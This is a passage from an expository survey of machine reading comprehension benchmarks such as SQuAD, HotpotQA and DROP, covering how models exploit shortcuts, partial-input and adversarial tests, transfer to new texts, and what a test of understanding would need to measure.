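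SQuAD's scores are low partly because its format makes answers harder to guess. A random guess on the Children's Book Test is right one time in ten, while a random phrase from a SQuAD passage has an average F1 of about 4. But even after allowing for chance, readers kept the smallest share of their score on SQuAD. Without the passage, the reader kept 63% of its above-chance score on names in the Children's Book Test. Without the question, the readers kept roughly 61% on Who Did What, 47% on CNN and 14% on SQuAD. Much of the CNN figure comes from answers being repeated often, since always choosing the most frequent entity scores 33.2%.

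Kaushik and Lipton called SQuAD "unusually carefully-designed", but their test can't detect shortcuts that depend on comparing the question with the passage, such as word overlap.

### Questions cut to a few words

A neural reader may need only part of the question. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2018) gave BiDAF only the first few words of each SQuAD question. Its F1 was 77.2 with the full question, 44.6 with four words, 25.0 with two and 14.9 with one. One word therefore helped little, but four words, such as "What did Tesla spend", were enough for more than half the normal score.

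Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, chose the words to remove separately for each question. They used Document Reader and a method called input reduction. If $f(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the reader gives to its answer $y$ for question $x$, the importance of word $i$ is

$$g(x_i) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i})$$

where $x_{-i}$ is the question without that word. A program removes an unimportant word, recalculates the importance of the rest, and continues for as long as the reader selects exactly the same span. It tries several orders of removal to find the shortest question.

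SQuAD questions average about 12 words, and the program could cut them to an average of 2.3. One passage says that Tesla used John Jacob Astor's money for his Colorado Springs experiments. When the question is "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", Document Reader answers correctly with a confidence of 0.78. When the question is cut to the single word "did", it gives the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

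In another passage, the Panthers practise at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford University. The question is where the Broncos practised, and the program removes "Broncos" first. Document Reader still answers "Stanford University", although nobody could now tell which team the question is about.

On 200 questions that Document Reader had answered correctly, people scored 80.6 F1 with the full wording and 31.7 with the cut version, so the cuts had removed information people need. This doesn't show that Document Reader ignores most of a normal question, because the program that cut the questions searched through many shortened versions for one that left the answer unchanged. Document Reader had also never trained on a question like "did", so its training hadn't taught it to give such questions low confidence.

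Feng and colleagues tested that explanation by training the reader further to spread its probability evenly over possible answers when a question was cut short. The shortest questions that preserved its answer then averaged 5.0 words, and its normal score rose slightly, from 77.4 to 78.0. Some of the original result was therefore due to overconfidence on strange input, which training can reduce.

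### One sentence is usually enough

Min, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents*, counted how many sentences of the passage a person needs to answer each of 50 random SQuAD questions. One sentence was enough for 45 questions, three questions needed two, and one needed three or more. The remaining question couldn't be answered from the passage. It asked for a famous English Victorian author whose papers are in a library, and the passage doesn't say that Charles Dickens was one. One sentence was enough for 92% of the answerable questions, close to the 97% (73 of 75) in Chen's CNN sample.

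They then built a network that scores each sentence separately and passes only the best ones, usually one or two out of five, to a reader. The table shows F1 on the development set for a simplified Document Reader and for DCN+, a later version of the Dynamic Coattention Network.

| Text | Simplified Document Reader | DCN+ |
|---|---|---|
| Whole passage | 79.9 | 83.1 |
| Selected sentences | 79.8 | 80.6 |
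| Only the sentence with the answer | 84.3 | 85.1 |

The simpler reader scored almost as well with only the selected sentences, and it ran 3.6 times faster. DCN+ lost 2.5 points, so it may have made some use of the rest of the passage. Both readers did best with only the sentence that contains the answer, which suggests that the other sentences mislead them more often than they help. Readers on SQuAD rarely have to combine sentences, but the selecting network still had to process every sentence to find the right one.

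### A question worked by hand

One SQuAD question is "When did hackers get into the Sony Pictures e-mail system?" The first sentence of the passage says that hackers targeted Sony Pictures Entertainment in November 2014 and released confidential e-mails. The second is about memos found among the e-mails, and the third is about a statement from a film company. A version of the rule of thumb that Weissenborn and colleagues described finds the answer in three steps:

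1. Find the answer type. "When" calls for a time.
2. Find the sentence that shares the most words with the question. The first sentence has "hackers", "Sony", "Pictures" and "e-mails".
3. Choose the phrase of the right type in that sentence, or the one nearest the shared words if there are several. The only time it mentions is "November 2014", which is correct.

BiDAF gives the same answer when the question is only "When". Now suppose the first sentence said this instead:

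> In November 2014 hackers released e-mails from the Sony Pictures system, which they had entered in June.

The correct answer is now "June", but the rule still gives "November 2014" because "hackers" and "e-mails" appear within five words of that date. None of the question's main words appear that close to "June". To answer correctly, a reader must recognise that "entered" means "got into" and that the hackers entered the system before they released the e-mails.

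FastQA made a similar mistake on a real question asking for the date of Fresno's record low temperature. The passage gives the date of the record high, in 1905, and then that of the record low, in 1913.

Weissenborn and colleagues also built a simpler program that does little more than apply the rule. It gives each span of up to ten words the score

$$g(s, e) = g_{\text{type}}(s, e) + g_{\text{context}}(s, e)$$

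A small network computes the first part by comparing the span and the words beside it with the question word, or with the noun after "what" or "which". The second part measures how many question words occur within 5, 10 and 20 words on each side of the span. The program has no LSTM and mostly ignores word order.

It scored 56.2 F1 on the development set, compared with 51.0 for the logistic regression baseline. FastQA, which adds an LSTM, scored 76.3. The rule alone therefore accounts for much of the early readers' performance, but they had clearly learned something more.

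### Easy and hard questions

Sugawara and colleagues used two similar shortcuts to divide 12 datasets into easy and hard questions. A question counted as hard if the baseline reader scored zero when given only the question's first two words, and if the answer was not in the sentence most similar to the question. Only 15.7% of SQuAD questions were hard by this definition, and BiDAF's F1 on them was 45.2, compared with 77.2 overall.

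Part of this drop comes from the method itself, which removes every question that BiDAF could get even partly right from two words. The effect is obvious on MCTest, where the reader scored 4.3% on the hard questions, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Splitting the questions by where the answer appears gives a cleaner comparison. The answer was in the sentence most similar to the question for 76.3% of questions, and BiDAF scored 80.6 on those and 66.4 on the rest.

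The researchers also labelled 30 easy and 30 hard SQuAD questions by hand, without knowing which were easy and which were hard. Among the valid questions, matching words was enough to answer 59% of the easy ones and 22% of the hard ones. Background knowledge was necessary for 23% of the easy ones and 48% of the hard ones. Hard questions were no more likely to require reading several sentences, but they were more often ambiguous, so some were hard because the question was flawed.

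### Shuffled and stripped text

Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, tested what the larger version of BERT needed from the text. They trained it on normal SQuAD 1.1 questions and tested it on altered versions of the development set. For some alterations, they also trained it on text altered in the same way. The table shows the F1 scores.

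| Text | Normal training | Training on changed text |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 91.5 | |
| Without "not", "every", "if" and similar words | 91.0 | not tested |
| Sentences in random order | 90.3 | not tested |
| Content words only | 80.7 | 85.4 |
| Only the sentence most similar to the question | 68.5 | not tested |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 62.1 | 82.4 |
| All words in the passage shuffled | 35.9 | 68.0 |
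| Every word replaced by a code | not tested | 61.2 |

The codes extend the idea of the CNN markers from names to all words. Each code shows only a word's part of speech and a number, so "Saint Bernadette Soubirous" becomes noun27, noun28 and noun29. The same word gets the same code in the question and the passage, so BERT could match repeated words but could not use their meanings. It still scored ten points higher than the logistic regression baseline did on ordinary text.

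BERT's score fell by 29 points when the words in each sentence were shuffled, which shows that it uses word order when available. But most of that loss disappeared with suitable training, so few of the questions require word order. The shuffling was incomplete, because the researchers kept the answer in one piece by cutting the text into runs as long as the answer and shuffling those. If the answer was three words long, the other three-word runs stayed intact too.

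Sugawara and colleagues noted that if a model answers a question without some feature of the text, the question doesn't require that feature. A model's failure doesn't prove that the feature is required, because another model might still succeed without it.

### People use cues too

People looking up a date in an encyclopedia often skim for numbers and familiar names because it is efficient, and doing so doesn't mean they can't read. Similarly, when a model answers correctly from only part of the input, the result counts against it only if people would have needed the missing text. A fair control gives people the same reduced input to see whether they can answer too.

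Hill and colleagues had already tested native speakers on the Children's Book Test without the passages. The speakers restored 52.0% of the missing names, about the same as the Gated-Attention Reader's 50.6% under the same condition. Those questions were easy to guess, so the model's score is not evidence of a weakness specific to machines.

Sugawara and colleagues took 20 questions from SQuAD and 20 from RACE, the multiple-choice set from school examinations, all of which BERT had answered correctly. They judged whether a person could still find good grounds for the answer in the changed text. The table shows the percentage of questions that people could solve alongside BERT's score.

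| Text | SQuAD, people | SQuAD, BERT | RACE, people | RACE, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content words only | 100 | 86.7 | 95 | 90 |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 70 | 70.5 | 75 | 85 |
| All words shuffled | 40 | 53.3 | 30 | 75 |
| Every word replaced by a code | 70 | 77.6 | 10 | 25 |

SQuAD was easy for both people and BERT, and they did about equally well, given how few questions there were. On fully shuffled RACE passages, BERT did much better than people. If it had solved only the 30% of questions that people could and guessed the rest, it would have scored about 48%, so it was probably using patterns in the answer options that people don't notice.

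Even this control isn't quite fair to people, because a model can learn such patterns from thousands of training questions. People would also need to practice with the reduced text, as Miller's researchers did with normal SQuAD questions.

Another control keeps the text complete but makes the cue point to a wrong answer, as in the altered Sony passage. Someone who skims can slow down when two dates both seem to answer the question. Distractor sentences test whether a reader does this, and they lowered the early neural readers' scores far more than people's.

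### Tests on current language models

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed words from natural language inference (NLI) examples and tested eight language models. In MNLI, an older dataset, words such as "not" and "never" often give away a contradiction. ANLI has fewer such cues because people wrote its examples to fool strong models. With all nouns removed, the seven models that answered without reasoning first kept 36% to 70% of their above-chance score on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Grok 4.7, which reasons first, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI.

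The models might have memorised MNLI, so the researchers made new examples from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. They made 168 in the style of MNLI and 148 without its best-known cues. When the nouns were removed, every model kept more of its score on the MNLI-style examples than on the others. When only nouns and verbs remained, which removes words like "not", the seven models tested did better on the examples without the cues. This is good evidence that the models use such cues, although other models wrote the new examples and usually only one person checked each.

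With the full text, however, all eight models got 93% to 98% of the cue-free examples right. The models can use the shortcut, but they can also answer correctly without it. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that a benchmark score "neither confirms nor refutes understanding".

Answering correctly from partial input can even take some skill. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models only the answer options from multiple-choice questions. GPT-5 got 55.7% right on a set of school science questions. In their written reasoning, models often tried to infer the missing question. Their guesses matched the real question 83% of the time when they chose the right answer, compared with 9% when they chose a wrong one.

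Other correct answers came from shallow reasoning. One question asked whether a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine, and its written reasoning was that the engine was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle. Written reasoning is only partial evidence of how a model reached its answer, but changing the options tests that explanation directly.

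Language models can also answer questions without the passage because they have already learned the answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the evidence from 1,519 yes-or-no questions about biomedicine, and the models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance score. The wording of the questions contained few clues to the answers, so the models were probably relying on biomedical knowledge.

Makers of new tests now try to filter out questions that models can answer without the text. *RECON* (2026) flagged a question if at least two of three models answered it correctly without the text. *SCOP* (2025) reports that a stricter filter removed 33,827 of 37,023 reading questions. That figure probably exaggerates how much the models knew. For questions with span answers, the filter combined each question and its answer into a yes-or-no question, and removed the original if either of two models answered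 yes. Two models answering at random would have removed three-quarters of these questions.

Another solution is to use recent news. In *OKBench* (2025), people guessed only 10% of the answers before reading the articles. *MemoReason* (2026) replaces the real names in a document with invented ones, much as DeepMind did with the CNN articles. Performance on questions that require an inference fell by around 10%, although the documents still contained the necessary information. The models may have relied partly on what they remembered about the real names, or the unfamiliar names may have made the documents harder to follow.

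## Do the scores carry over to new texts and new kinds of question?

By 2020, research teams had run more than 100 programs on the same 9,533 hidden SQuAD questions. With so many attempts, designers could have gradually fitted their programs to those particular questions, a problem called adaptive overfitting. A program trained on Wikipedia paragraphs may also do badly on other kinds of text, even if it has not overfitted the test.

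### Four new test sets

Miller and colleagues, whose own scores were the strongest human baseline for SQuAD, built four new test sets to tell the two problems apart. They followed the original SQuAD procedure as closely as they could, using the same instructions, web interface and pay (adjusted for inflation). For the first set, they drew 48 unused articles from Stanford's list of 10,000 and took the text as it stood around June 2016. The other three sets came from New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They then ran the leaderboard programs on all four sets without retraining them.

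A program's score can fall between an old test $S$ and a new test $S'$ for three reasons. Let $F_D$ be its average score on every question that the method could have produced from the old source, and $F_{D'}$ the same for the new source. Then

$$F_S - F_{S'} = (F_S - F_D) + (F_D - F_{D'}) + (F_{D'} - F_{S'})$$

The first bracket is overfitting to the old test, the second is the effect of the change in text, and the third is chance variation in which new questions the researchers drew. With thousands of questions, the third is small. The second should also be small on the new Wikipedia set, because the source is the same, so a large fall there would point to overfitting.

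| Source of the text | Questions | Average change for programs (F1) | Change for people (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia articles | 7,938 | about −1.5 | −2.7 |
| New York Times | 10,065 | −3.8 | −0.1 |
| Reddit | 9,803 | −14.0 | −2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 9,885 | −17.4 | −3.0 |

Programs scored almost as well on the new Wikipedia questions as on the old ones. Each extra point on the old test went with about 0.92 points on the new one, across the whole range of scores. If teams had been fitting the old test, later programs should have gained much less on the new one. The strongest programs did lose slightly more than the weakest, but human readers, who had never tuned themselves to the test, lost just as much as the strongest programs.

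Miller and colleagues also found no sign of overfitting to the public development set, except in three programs whose makers had trained them directly on it.

The other three sets give a very different result.

| Reader | SQuAD | New Wikipedia | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 |
| BERT, a later entry | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 83.8 | 69.2 |
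| BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 |

XLNet matched the human readers on both Wikipedia sets but was more than ten points behind them on Amazon product reviews. People did about equally well on the new Wikipedia set and the reviews, so it is unlikely that the review questions were simply worse. Programs that scored higher on SQuAD also lost fewer points on the reviews, so progress on SQuAD did carry over, but not enough to bring them to the human level there.

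Nobody has a good explanation for the size of these losses. The researchers checked whether the new sets had harder types of answer, less similar grammar between question and passage, or more questions that need background knowledge. The sets did differ somewhat; for example, about 20% of the Reddit questions they labelled required world knowledge to match the wording, compared with 8% on SQuAD. But adjusting the SQuAD scores for such differences accounted for very little of the drop. XLNet also lost about 40 points of exact match on the New York Times set, but a close variant of the model did not, and unusual punctuation characters were not the cause.

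### Training on several datasets

One possible remedy is more varied training. Fisch, Talmor and colleagues tested this with a contest, described in *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (2019). They converted 18 datasets to SQuAD's format, gave the ten teams six for training, and scored the teams' programs on the other twelve. They kept six of those twelve secret from the teams.

Baidu's D-Net, which combined XLNet with another pretrained model, won with an average F1 of 72.5. The organisers' BERT scored 61.8. On development questions from the six training datasets, the two systems scored 84.1 and 76.3. Some of the difference between these two sets of scores must come from the datasets, because people don't score equally well on all of them. The contest is therefore a less clean experiment than Miller's, which changed little except the source of the text.

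The systems that did best on familiar datasets generally did best on unfamiliar ones too. The top three systems all used XLNet, so better pretraining seems to have helped more than any special technique for transfer.

Fisch and colleagues also gave BERT a small amount of training data from six of the unfamiliar datasets, training it separately for each. Its average score rose by 4.6 points, but it caught up with D-Net on only one of the six. A lack of examples in the right style was therefore only part of the problem.

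Miller's group ran some of the contest entries on its own test sets. Apple's entry scored higher on the Reddit and Amazon sets than any program trained only on SQuAD, but many other entries gained little or nothing from the extra data. All of them scored well below people.

### New datasets for old flaws

SQuAD's question writers had the answer in front of them, which encouraged them to reuse its words. For NewsQA, Trischler and colleagues showed question writers only the headline and summary points of a CNN article. Other workers then looked for the answers in the full text and found that about 9.5% of the questions had none. Some questions require connecting two sentences. To answer "Where is Brittanee Drexel from?", a reader has to link a sentence about the mother of a 17-year-old student from Rochester, New York, to the next sentence, which gives Brittanee's name.

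Word matching is much less useful on NewsQA than on SQuAD. A program that picks the sentence that shares the most words with the question, giving rare words more weight, found the right sentence for 79.4% of SQuAD questions but only 35.4% of NewsQA questions. NewsQA's articles are longer than SQuAD's paragraphs, but SQuAD remained much easier even with its paragraphs joined into texts of similar length.

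Natural Questions uses searches that people typed into Google for their own purposes, without a passage whose wording they could copy. Crowdworkers then marked the answer to each question in a Wikipedia page.

Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) built *TriviaQA* from 95,956 questions on trivia and quiz websites and collected documents for them later. One question is which 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War, and the answer is *The Guns of Navarone*. In a sample with Wikipedia documents, 40% of the questions required information from several sentences, about three times the share in SQuAD. A program chose the documents by keeping any search result or Wikipedia article that contained the answer's text, so some do not support the answer.

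That also affects the human score of about 80%. The person taking the test had to abstain on roughly a fifth of the questions because the documents lacked the necessary facts, so the score depends more on what the documents contain than on how well people read.

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) was a response to the finding that one sentence is enough to answer most SQuAD questions. Workers saw two linked Wikipedia paragraphs and wrote questions that needed both. An invented example is "Where was the director of this film born?", where one article names the director and another gives the birthplace. The dataset has 113,000 questions, and the workers also marked the sentences that support each answer. In the usual version, as *F1 is Not Enough!* (2020) describes it, a reader gets ten articles, eight of them distractors.

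A question meant to require two paragraphs can sometimes be answered from one. If only one of the ten articles mentions anybody's birthplace, a reader can answer the invented question without identifying the director. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) found that many HotpotQA questions can be answered in a single step like this.

The fifth dataset, *DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019), adds counting, sorting and arithmetic. Its 96,567 questions are mostly about American football games and history. In one passage, a painting sells for $16.3 million, above its high estimate of $12 million, and the question is how large the difference was. BiDAF finds the right sentence but answers "$16.3 million". In another passage, a king sails to Castile in 1517 and travels to Barcelona in 1518. The question is which of the two he went to first, and BiDAF answers "Aragon", which is not one of the choices.

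The table shows the gap between human and machine scores on three of these datasets when each was released. The scores are F1 for NewsQA and DROP, and the percentage of correct answers for TriviaQA.

| Dataset | Best machine | People |
|---|---|---|
| NewsQA | 50.1 | 69.4 |
| TriviaQA | 40 | 79.7 |
| DROP, existing systems | 32.7 | 96.4 |
| DROP, with a new model that can add and count | 47.0 | 96.4 |

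The NewsQA figures come from a sample of 1,000 questions. On SQuAD, the same people scored only 12 points higher than the same network.

These gaps have since narrowed considerably, at least where recent figures exist. By 2020 a BERT-based model with extra parts for arithmetic scored 79.9 F1 on DROP. In the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues, the three judge models accepted between 83% and 87% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers to a sample of DROP questions, and the strictest judge accepted 84.6% of Mixtral 8x7B's answers on HotpotQA. The Llama and Mixtral models date from 2023 or 2024, and stronger ones have appeared since. HotpotQA is still in use. *KGCaRe*, published in August 2026, describes a test on 500 of its questions.

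### Questions written to beat a model

DROP's question writers could submit only questions that BiDAF, running in the background, got wrong. Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) studied this method by itself in *Beat the AI*, without requiring arithmetic or any other special kind of question.

Each worker read a SQuAD passage, wrote a question and highlighted the answer. A model then answered the same question. If its answer had an F1 above 40% against the worker's, the model won and the worker had to try again. The researchers did this with BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, and collected 12,000 questions with each. Workers beat BiDAF in 59% of their attempts and RoBERTa in 44%.

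The questions that were kept used more paraphrase, comparison and background knowledge than SQuAD's. Bartolo's group removed the 12% to 17% of test-set questions for which none of three other people gave a matching answer. The table shows F1 scores for the rest. Each question has only one reference answer, so the SQuAD scores are lower than usual.

| Reader | Training data | SQuAD | Against BiDAF | Against BERT | Against RoBERTa |
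|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | SQuAD | 70.1 | 21.3 | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| BERT | SQuAD | 86.9 | 60.5 | 35.9 | 28.9 |
| RoBERTa | SQuAD | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
| BERT | SQuAD and all three new sets | 87.2 | 71.0 | 62.2 | 54.2 |
| RoBERTa | SQuAD and all three new sets | 86.9 | 74.1 | 65.1 | 52.7 |
| People | | not tested | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |

People also found the later sets harder, but only slightly. RoBERTa scored almost 60 points lower on questions written to make it fail than on ordinary SQuAD questions, and training on the new questions recovered less than half of that loss.

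Part of the loss comes from how the questions were selected rather than from a failure of understanding, because the method picks questions that one particular network gets wrong. BERT did slightly better than RoBERTa on the questions written against RoBERTa, and RoBERTa did better on those written against BERT. Bartolo and colleagues measured this effect by retraining the same models from different random starting values. The original BERT had, by design, matched none of the answers in its set. Retrained copies matched 19% of them in the test portion, with an F1 of 29.4, so that much of the difficulty was specific to the original copy and not to BERT in general.

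Such tests also go out of date. After training on everything, RoBERTa was within five points of people on the questions written against BiDAF.

Questions written to beat an older model are still useful for training a newer one, though. After training on 10,000 questions written to beat BiDAF, RoBERTa scored 39.9 F1 on questions written to beat RoBERTa itself. Training on questions written to beat RoBERTa instead gave 41.0, only slightly better, and training on ordinary SQuAD questions gave 22.1. BiDAF, by contrast, learned almost nothing from the questions that had beaten it. Trained only on those, it scored 11.6 F1 on new ones of the same kind, worse than after ordinary SQuAD training.

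### Small edits that change the answer

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), experts made small edits to existing test questions, usually changing the right answer. A question and its edited versions form a contrast set. The experts made these edits without using models, because questions chosen because one model gets them wrong may mostly reflect that model's quirks.

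In one passage from Quoref, the dataset about what pronouns refer to, the secret agent Matt Helm must stop Tung-Tze, "armed with spy gadgets". The edited passage says that he must stop Tung-Tze "even though he is armed with spy gadgets". The question is who has the gadgets, and the edit changes the answer from Helm to Tung-Tze. Nearly all the words stay the same, so a reader that relies on word overlap will tend to give the same answer both times. AddSent instead changes the passage in a way that should not affect the answer.

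Besides the ordinary score on the edited questions, there is a stricter measure called consistency. If $C_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ contrast sets, including the original question, and $f$ is the model, then

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \prod_{(x,\,y) \in C_i} [\,f(x) = y\,]$$

where the square bracket is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A single mistake makes the product zero, so a model gets credit for a set only if it answers every version correctly.

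| Dataset | Model | Original test | Edited questions | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | MTMSN (BERT with arithmetic) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | XLNet | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| BoolQ | RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| ROPES | RoBERTa | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |

Low consistency scores look worse than they are, because the model has to get several answers right at once. Each set in the ROPES row has just one edited question, and the scores are exact matches, so we can estimate this effect. If success on the original question were unrelated to success on the edited one, the model would get both right about 15.5% of the time (0.477 × 0.325). It actually did so 17.6% of the time, so a correct answer to the original was a poor guide to whether the model could handle a slightly different version.

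The scores may have fallen because the experts wrote harder questions. People's scores on Quoref also fell, from 95.2 to 88.4, which is nearly half of XLNet's 15-point loss. On ROPES, people lost only 3 points. The researchers did not test people on DROP, where some of the edits deliberately made questions harder by adding reasoning steps. But the model did better on those edits (67.5 F1) than on ones that only changed the order of events (47.3). In DROP's original questions about which event came first, the answer usually followed the order of the paragraph, so a model could learn that order as a shortcut.

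Gardner and colleagues point out that a contrast set can reveal a model's weaknesses but cannot show that it has none, because nobody can write every possible edit. For most datasets, each edit took an expert one to three minutes, so about a week's work can produce 1,000 of them.

### Edits made by Wikipedia's own editors

Researchers write contrast sets and distractor sentences to find weaknesses in models. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, instead used Wikipedia edits that had been made for other reasons. They searched Wikipedia's revision history for versions of SQuAD passages before and after an edit, and kept the questions whose reference answers still appeared in the new text.

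Most edits to the passages made hardly any difference. None of 16 pretrained readers, from DistilBERT to DeBERTa, lost more than about 1.5% of its F1 overall. The kind of edit mattered little, and vandalism sometimes even raised scores. Whether the edit changed the sentence containing the answer mattered more.

The researchers then gave language models the cases that had misled these older readers. On 234 such questions from SQuAD 1.1, the share of responses containing a reference answer fell from 93.2% to 85.9% for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, and from 87.6% to 73.9% for Llama 3.1 8B.

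GPT-4o's loss may be due to flawed questions more than to a weakness in the model. When people checked 210 edited passages that had misled the older models, they judged that 14% no longer allowed a correct answer. Those passages came from SQuAD 2.0, but if a similar share of the 234 questions are flawed, the highest score any model could be expected to reach is about 86%. Llama's drop is too large to explain this way.

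On edited passages from other datasets, 13 small open models lost an average of 4.7% of their score on HotpotQA and 22% on DROP. The DROP figure is doubtful because the filter can miss a change in the correct answer. For example, correcting the length of a field goal may change which player kicked the longest one, but both names remain in the passage, so the old reference answer passes the filter. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that the language models may have seen the original passages in training, which would raise their scores on those passages and exaggerate the loss on the edited ones.

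### From paragraphs to novels

Language models can now take in far more text than a paragraph, and researchers have moved to questions about whole books. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes one such test, NovelQA, with 2,305 questions that experts wrote about 89 novels. Some are about a single detail, and others require combining several parts of the story.

*NovelHopQA* (June 2025) separately varies the length of the extracts, from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the number of steps needed to answer each question, from one to four. Accuracy fell as either increased. A model that can accept a long text therefore cannot necessarily connect facts that are far apart in it.

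The books in *SagaScale* (January 2026) average more than 250,000 tokens in English and 320,000 in Chinese, over a thousand times the length of a typical SQuAD passage. Most of the 12 models struggled at this length, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did well. Giving a model the whole book could work much better than having it search for relevant extracts, although letting it search repeatedly removed much of the disadvantage. Stronger models have since come out, so these results may already understate what the best ones can do.

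Tests of this kind rely on novels largely because few other good documents of more than 100,000 tokens are freely available, according to *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025). NovelHopQA uses only public-domain books from Project Gutenberg. The English in these books is often old-fashioned, and the results may not apply to contracts or technical manuals.

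Famous novels also bring back the problem DeepMind tried to solve by hiding names in news articles. A language model has probably seen summaries and discussions of these books, and perhaps the books themselves. SagaScale's questions and answers come from outside sources such as Wikipedia pages, which are in most models' training data. A model could therefore answer some of the questions without using the novel, and asking them without the book would show how many.

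## What would a test have to measure to show understanding?

A high score is good evidence of understanding only if three things are true:

- The questions cover what a reader should grasp from the passage.
- A system has to understand the passage to answer them correctly.
- The score holds for other questions and other texts.

Psychologists who design tests would treat this as a problem of construct validity. A construct is an abstract quality such as vocabulary or comprehension, and a test has construct validity if its scores justify the conclusions people draw about that quality. *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension* (Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa, 2020) applied a standard list of six aspects of validity to reading tests for machines.

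| Aspect | What it means for a reading test |
|---|---|
| Content | The questions cover the full range of reading skills. |
| Substantive | Correct answers come from the reading process that the designers want to measure. |
| Structural | The scoring reflects the different parts of the skill, not just one total. |
| Generalizability | The reference answers are reliable, and results hold on other datasets. |
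| External | Scores relate as expected to scores on other language tasks. |
| Consequential | The designers consider what happens when people use a high-scoring system, including attacks and social bias. |

They considered the substantive aspect the most important. SQuAD's two scores depend only on the final answer, so they don't show how a reader arrived at it.

### What should the questions cover?

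SQuAD's crowdworkers chose their own questions about each paragraph. *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* (Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues, 2020) objected that designers of reading tests rarely begin by deciding what a system should know after reading. People tend to ask about what interests them and skip what seems obvious, even when it is essential. Later datasets have harder questions, but these don't necessarily test what a user needs the system to know.

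Dunietz and colleagues proposed a "template of understanding" for short stories, based on research into what people keep track of as they read. It has four kinds of question:

- **Spatial:** where people and things are, and how that changes.
- **Temporal:** what happens, and in what order.
- **Causal:** how events and conditions lead to other events.
- **Motivational:** how beliefs, wishes and feelings lead to actions.

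The passage below is adapted from one of their examples. The table compares questions in the style of SQuAD with questions from the template.

> It was raining. When Allie came home, Rover ran outside. He felt the rain, barked and ran straight back in.

| Type | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Who came home? | Allie |
| SQuAD | What did Rover feel? | the rain |
| SQuAD | What did Rover do when Allie came home? | ran outside |
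| Spatial | Where is Rover at the end? | In the house |
| Temporal | Was it still raining when he went back in? | Yes |
| Causal | How was Rover able to get out? | Allie opened the door. |
| Motivational | Why did Rover go back in instead of staying outside? | He didn't want to get wet, and it was dry inside. |

A reader can answer the SQuAD-style questions by matching words and copying a span, but it can't copy the template's answers because the passage doesn't mention a house, a door or getting wet. A crowdworker could still have asked the last question for SQuAD and highlighted "felt the rain", but a reader could pick that span without knowing why rain would send a dog indoors. A full answer under the template is a chain of reasons: running in would put Rover inside, rain doesn't fall inside, and most dogs would rather stay dry.

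Dunietz and colleagues tried the idea on two stories from RACE, the set of school examinations. In one, an old man offers to show a driver, Mr. Green, the way to a hotel. The old man directs him twelve miles to the old man's own house, and only then says that the hotel is nine miles back. RACE has five questions about this story, including how far the hotel was from where the two men met. The template's questions include why the old man offered to come along instead of just giving directions. RACE also has a question about why the old man didn't stop the car at the hotel, so the template's main advantage here is that it covers the story more thoroughly.

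The researchers wrote 201 multiple-choice questions about the two stories, in groups that asked for the same information in different ways. XLNet scored about 82% on RACE itself.

| | Guessing | XLNet | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions | 15% | 37% | 96% |
| Groups with every version correct | 4% | 20% | 93% |

If XLNet's success on one version had been unrelated to its success on another, it would have got both right about 14% of the time (0.37 × 0.37). It actually got both right 20% of the time, which isn't much higher, so one correct answer was weak evidence that it understood the fact.

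The experiment was small, and many of the wrong options were deliberately written with words from the passage, which are known to mislead such readers. It is also weak evidence about current models. The eight that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested in 2026 correctly classified nearly all of the inference examples that lacked the best-known cues.

Sugawara and colleagues sort questions by how deeply a reader must understand the text to answer them. They use an influential psychological model in which people represent a text at three levels. The surface structure is the text's words and grammar, the textbase is its statements and the links between them, and the situation model is a coherent picture of the events that also draws on what the reader already knows.

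In one example, a princess climbs out of a tower while her mother is asleep, then wanders into a forest. A reader needs only the surface structure to say who climbed out. To say where she went after escaping, the reader should connect "escaping" with the climb, although a program could answer just by looking for a place. To say what would have happened if her mother had been awake, the reader needs a situation model, because the story doesn't describe that.

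Sugawara and colleagues concluded that most existing datasets barely test this last level. They suggested asking the same question about several versions of a passage in which small changes lead to different answers, much as contrast sets do.

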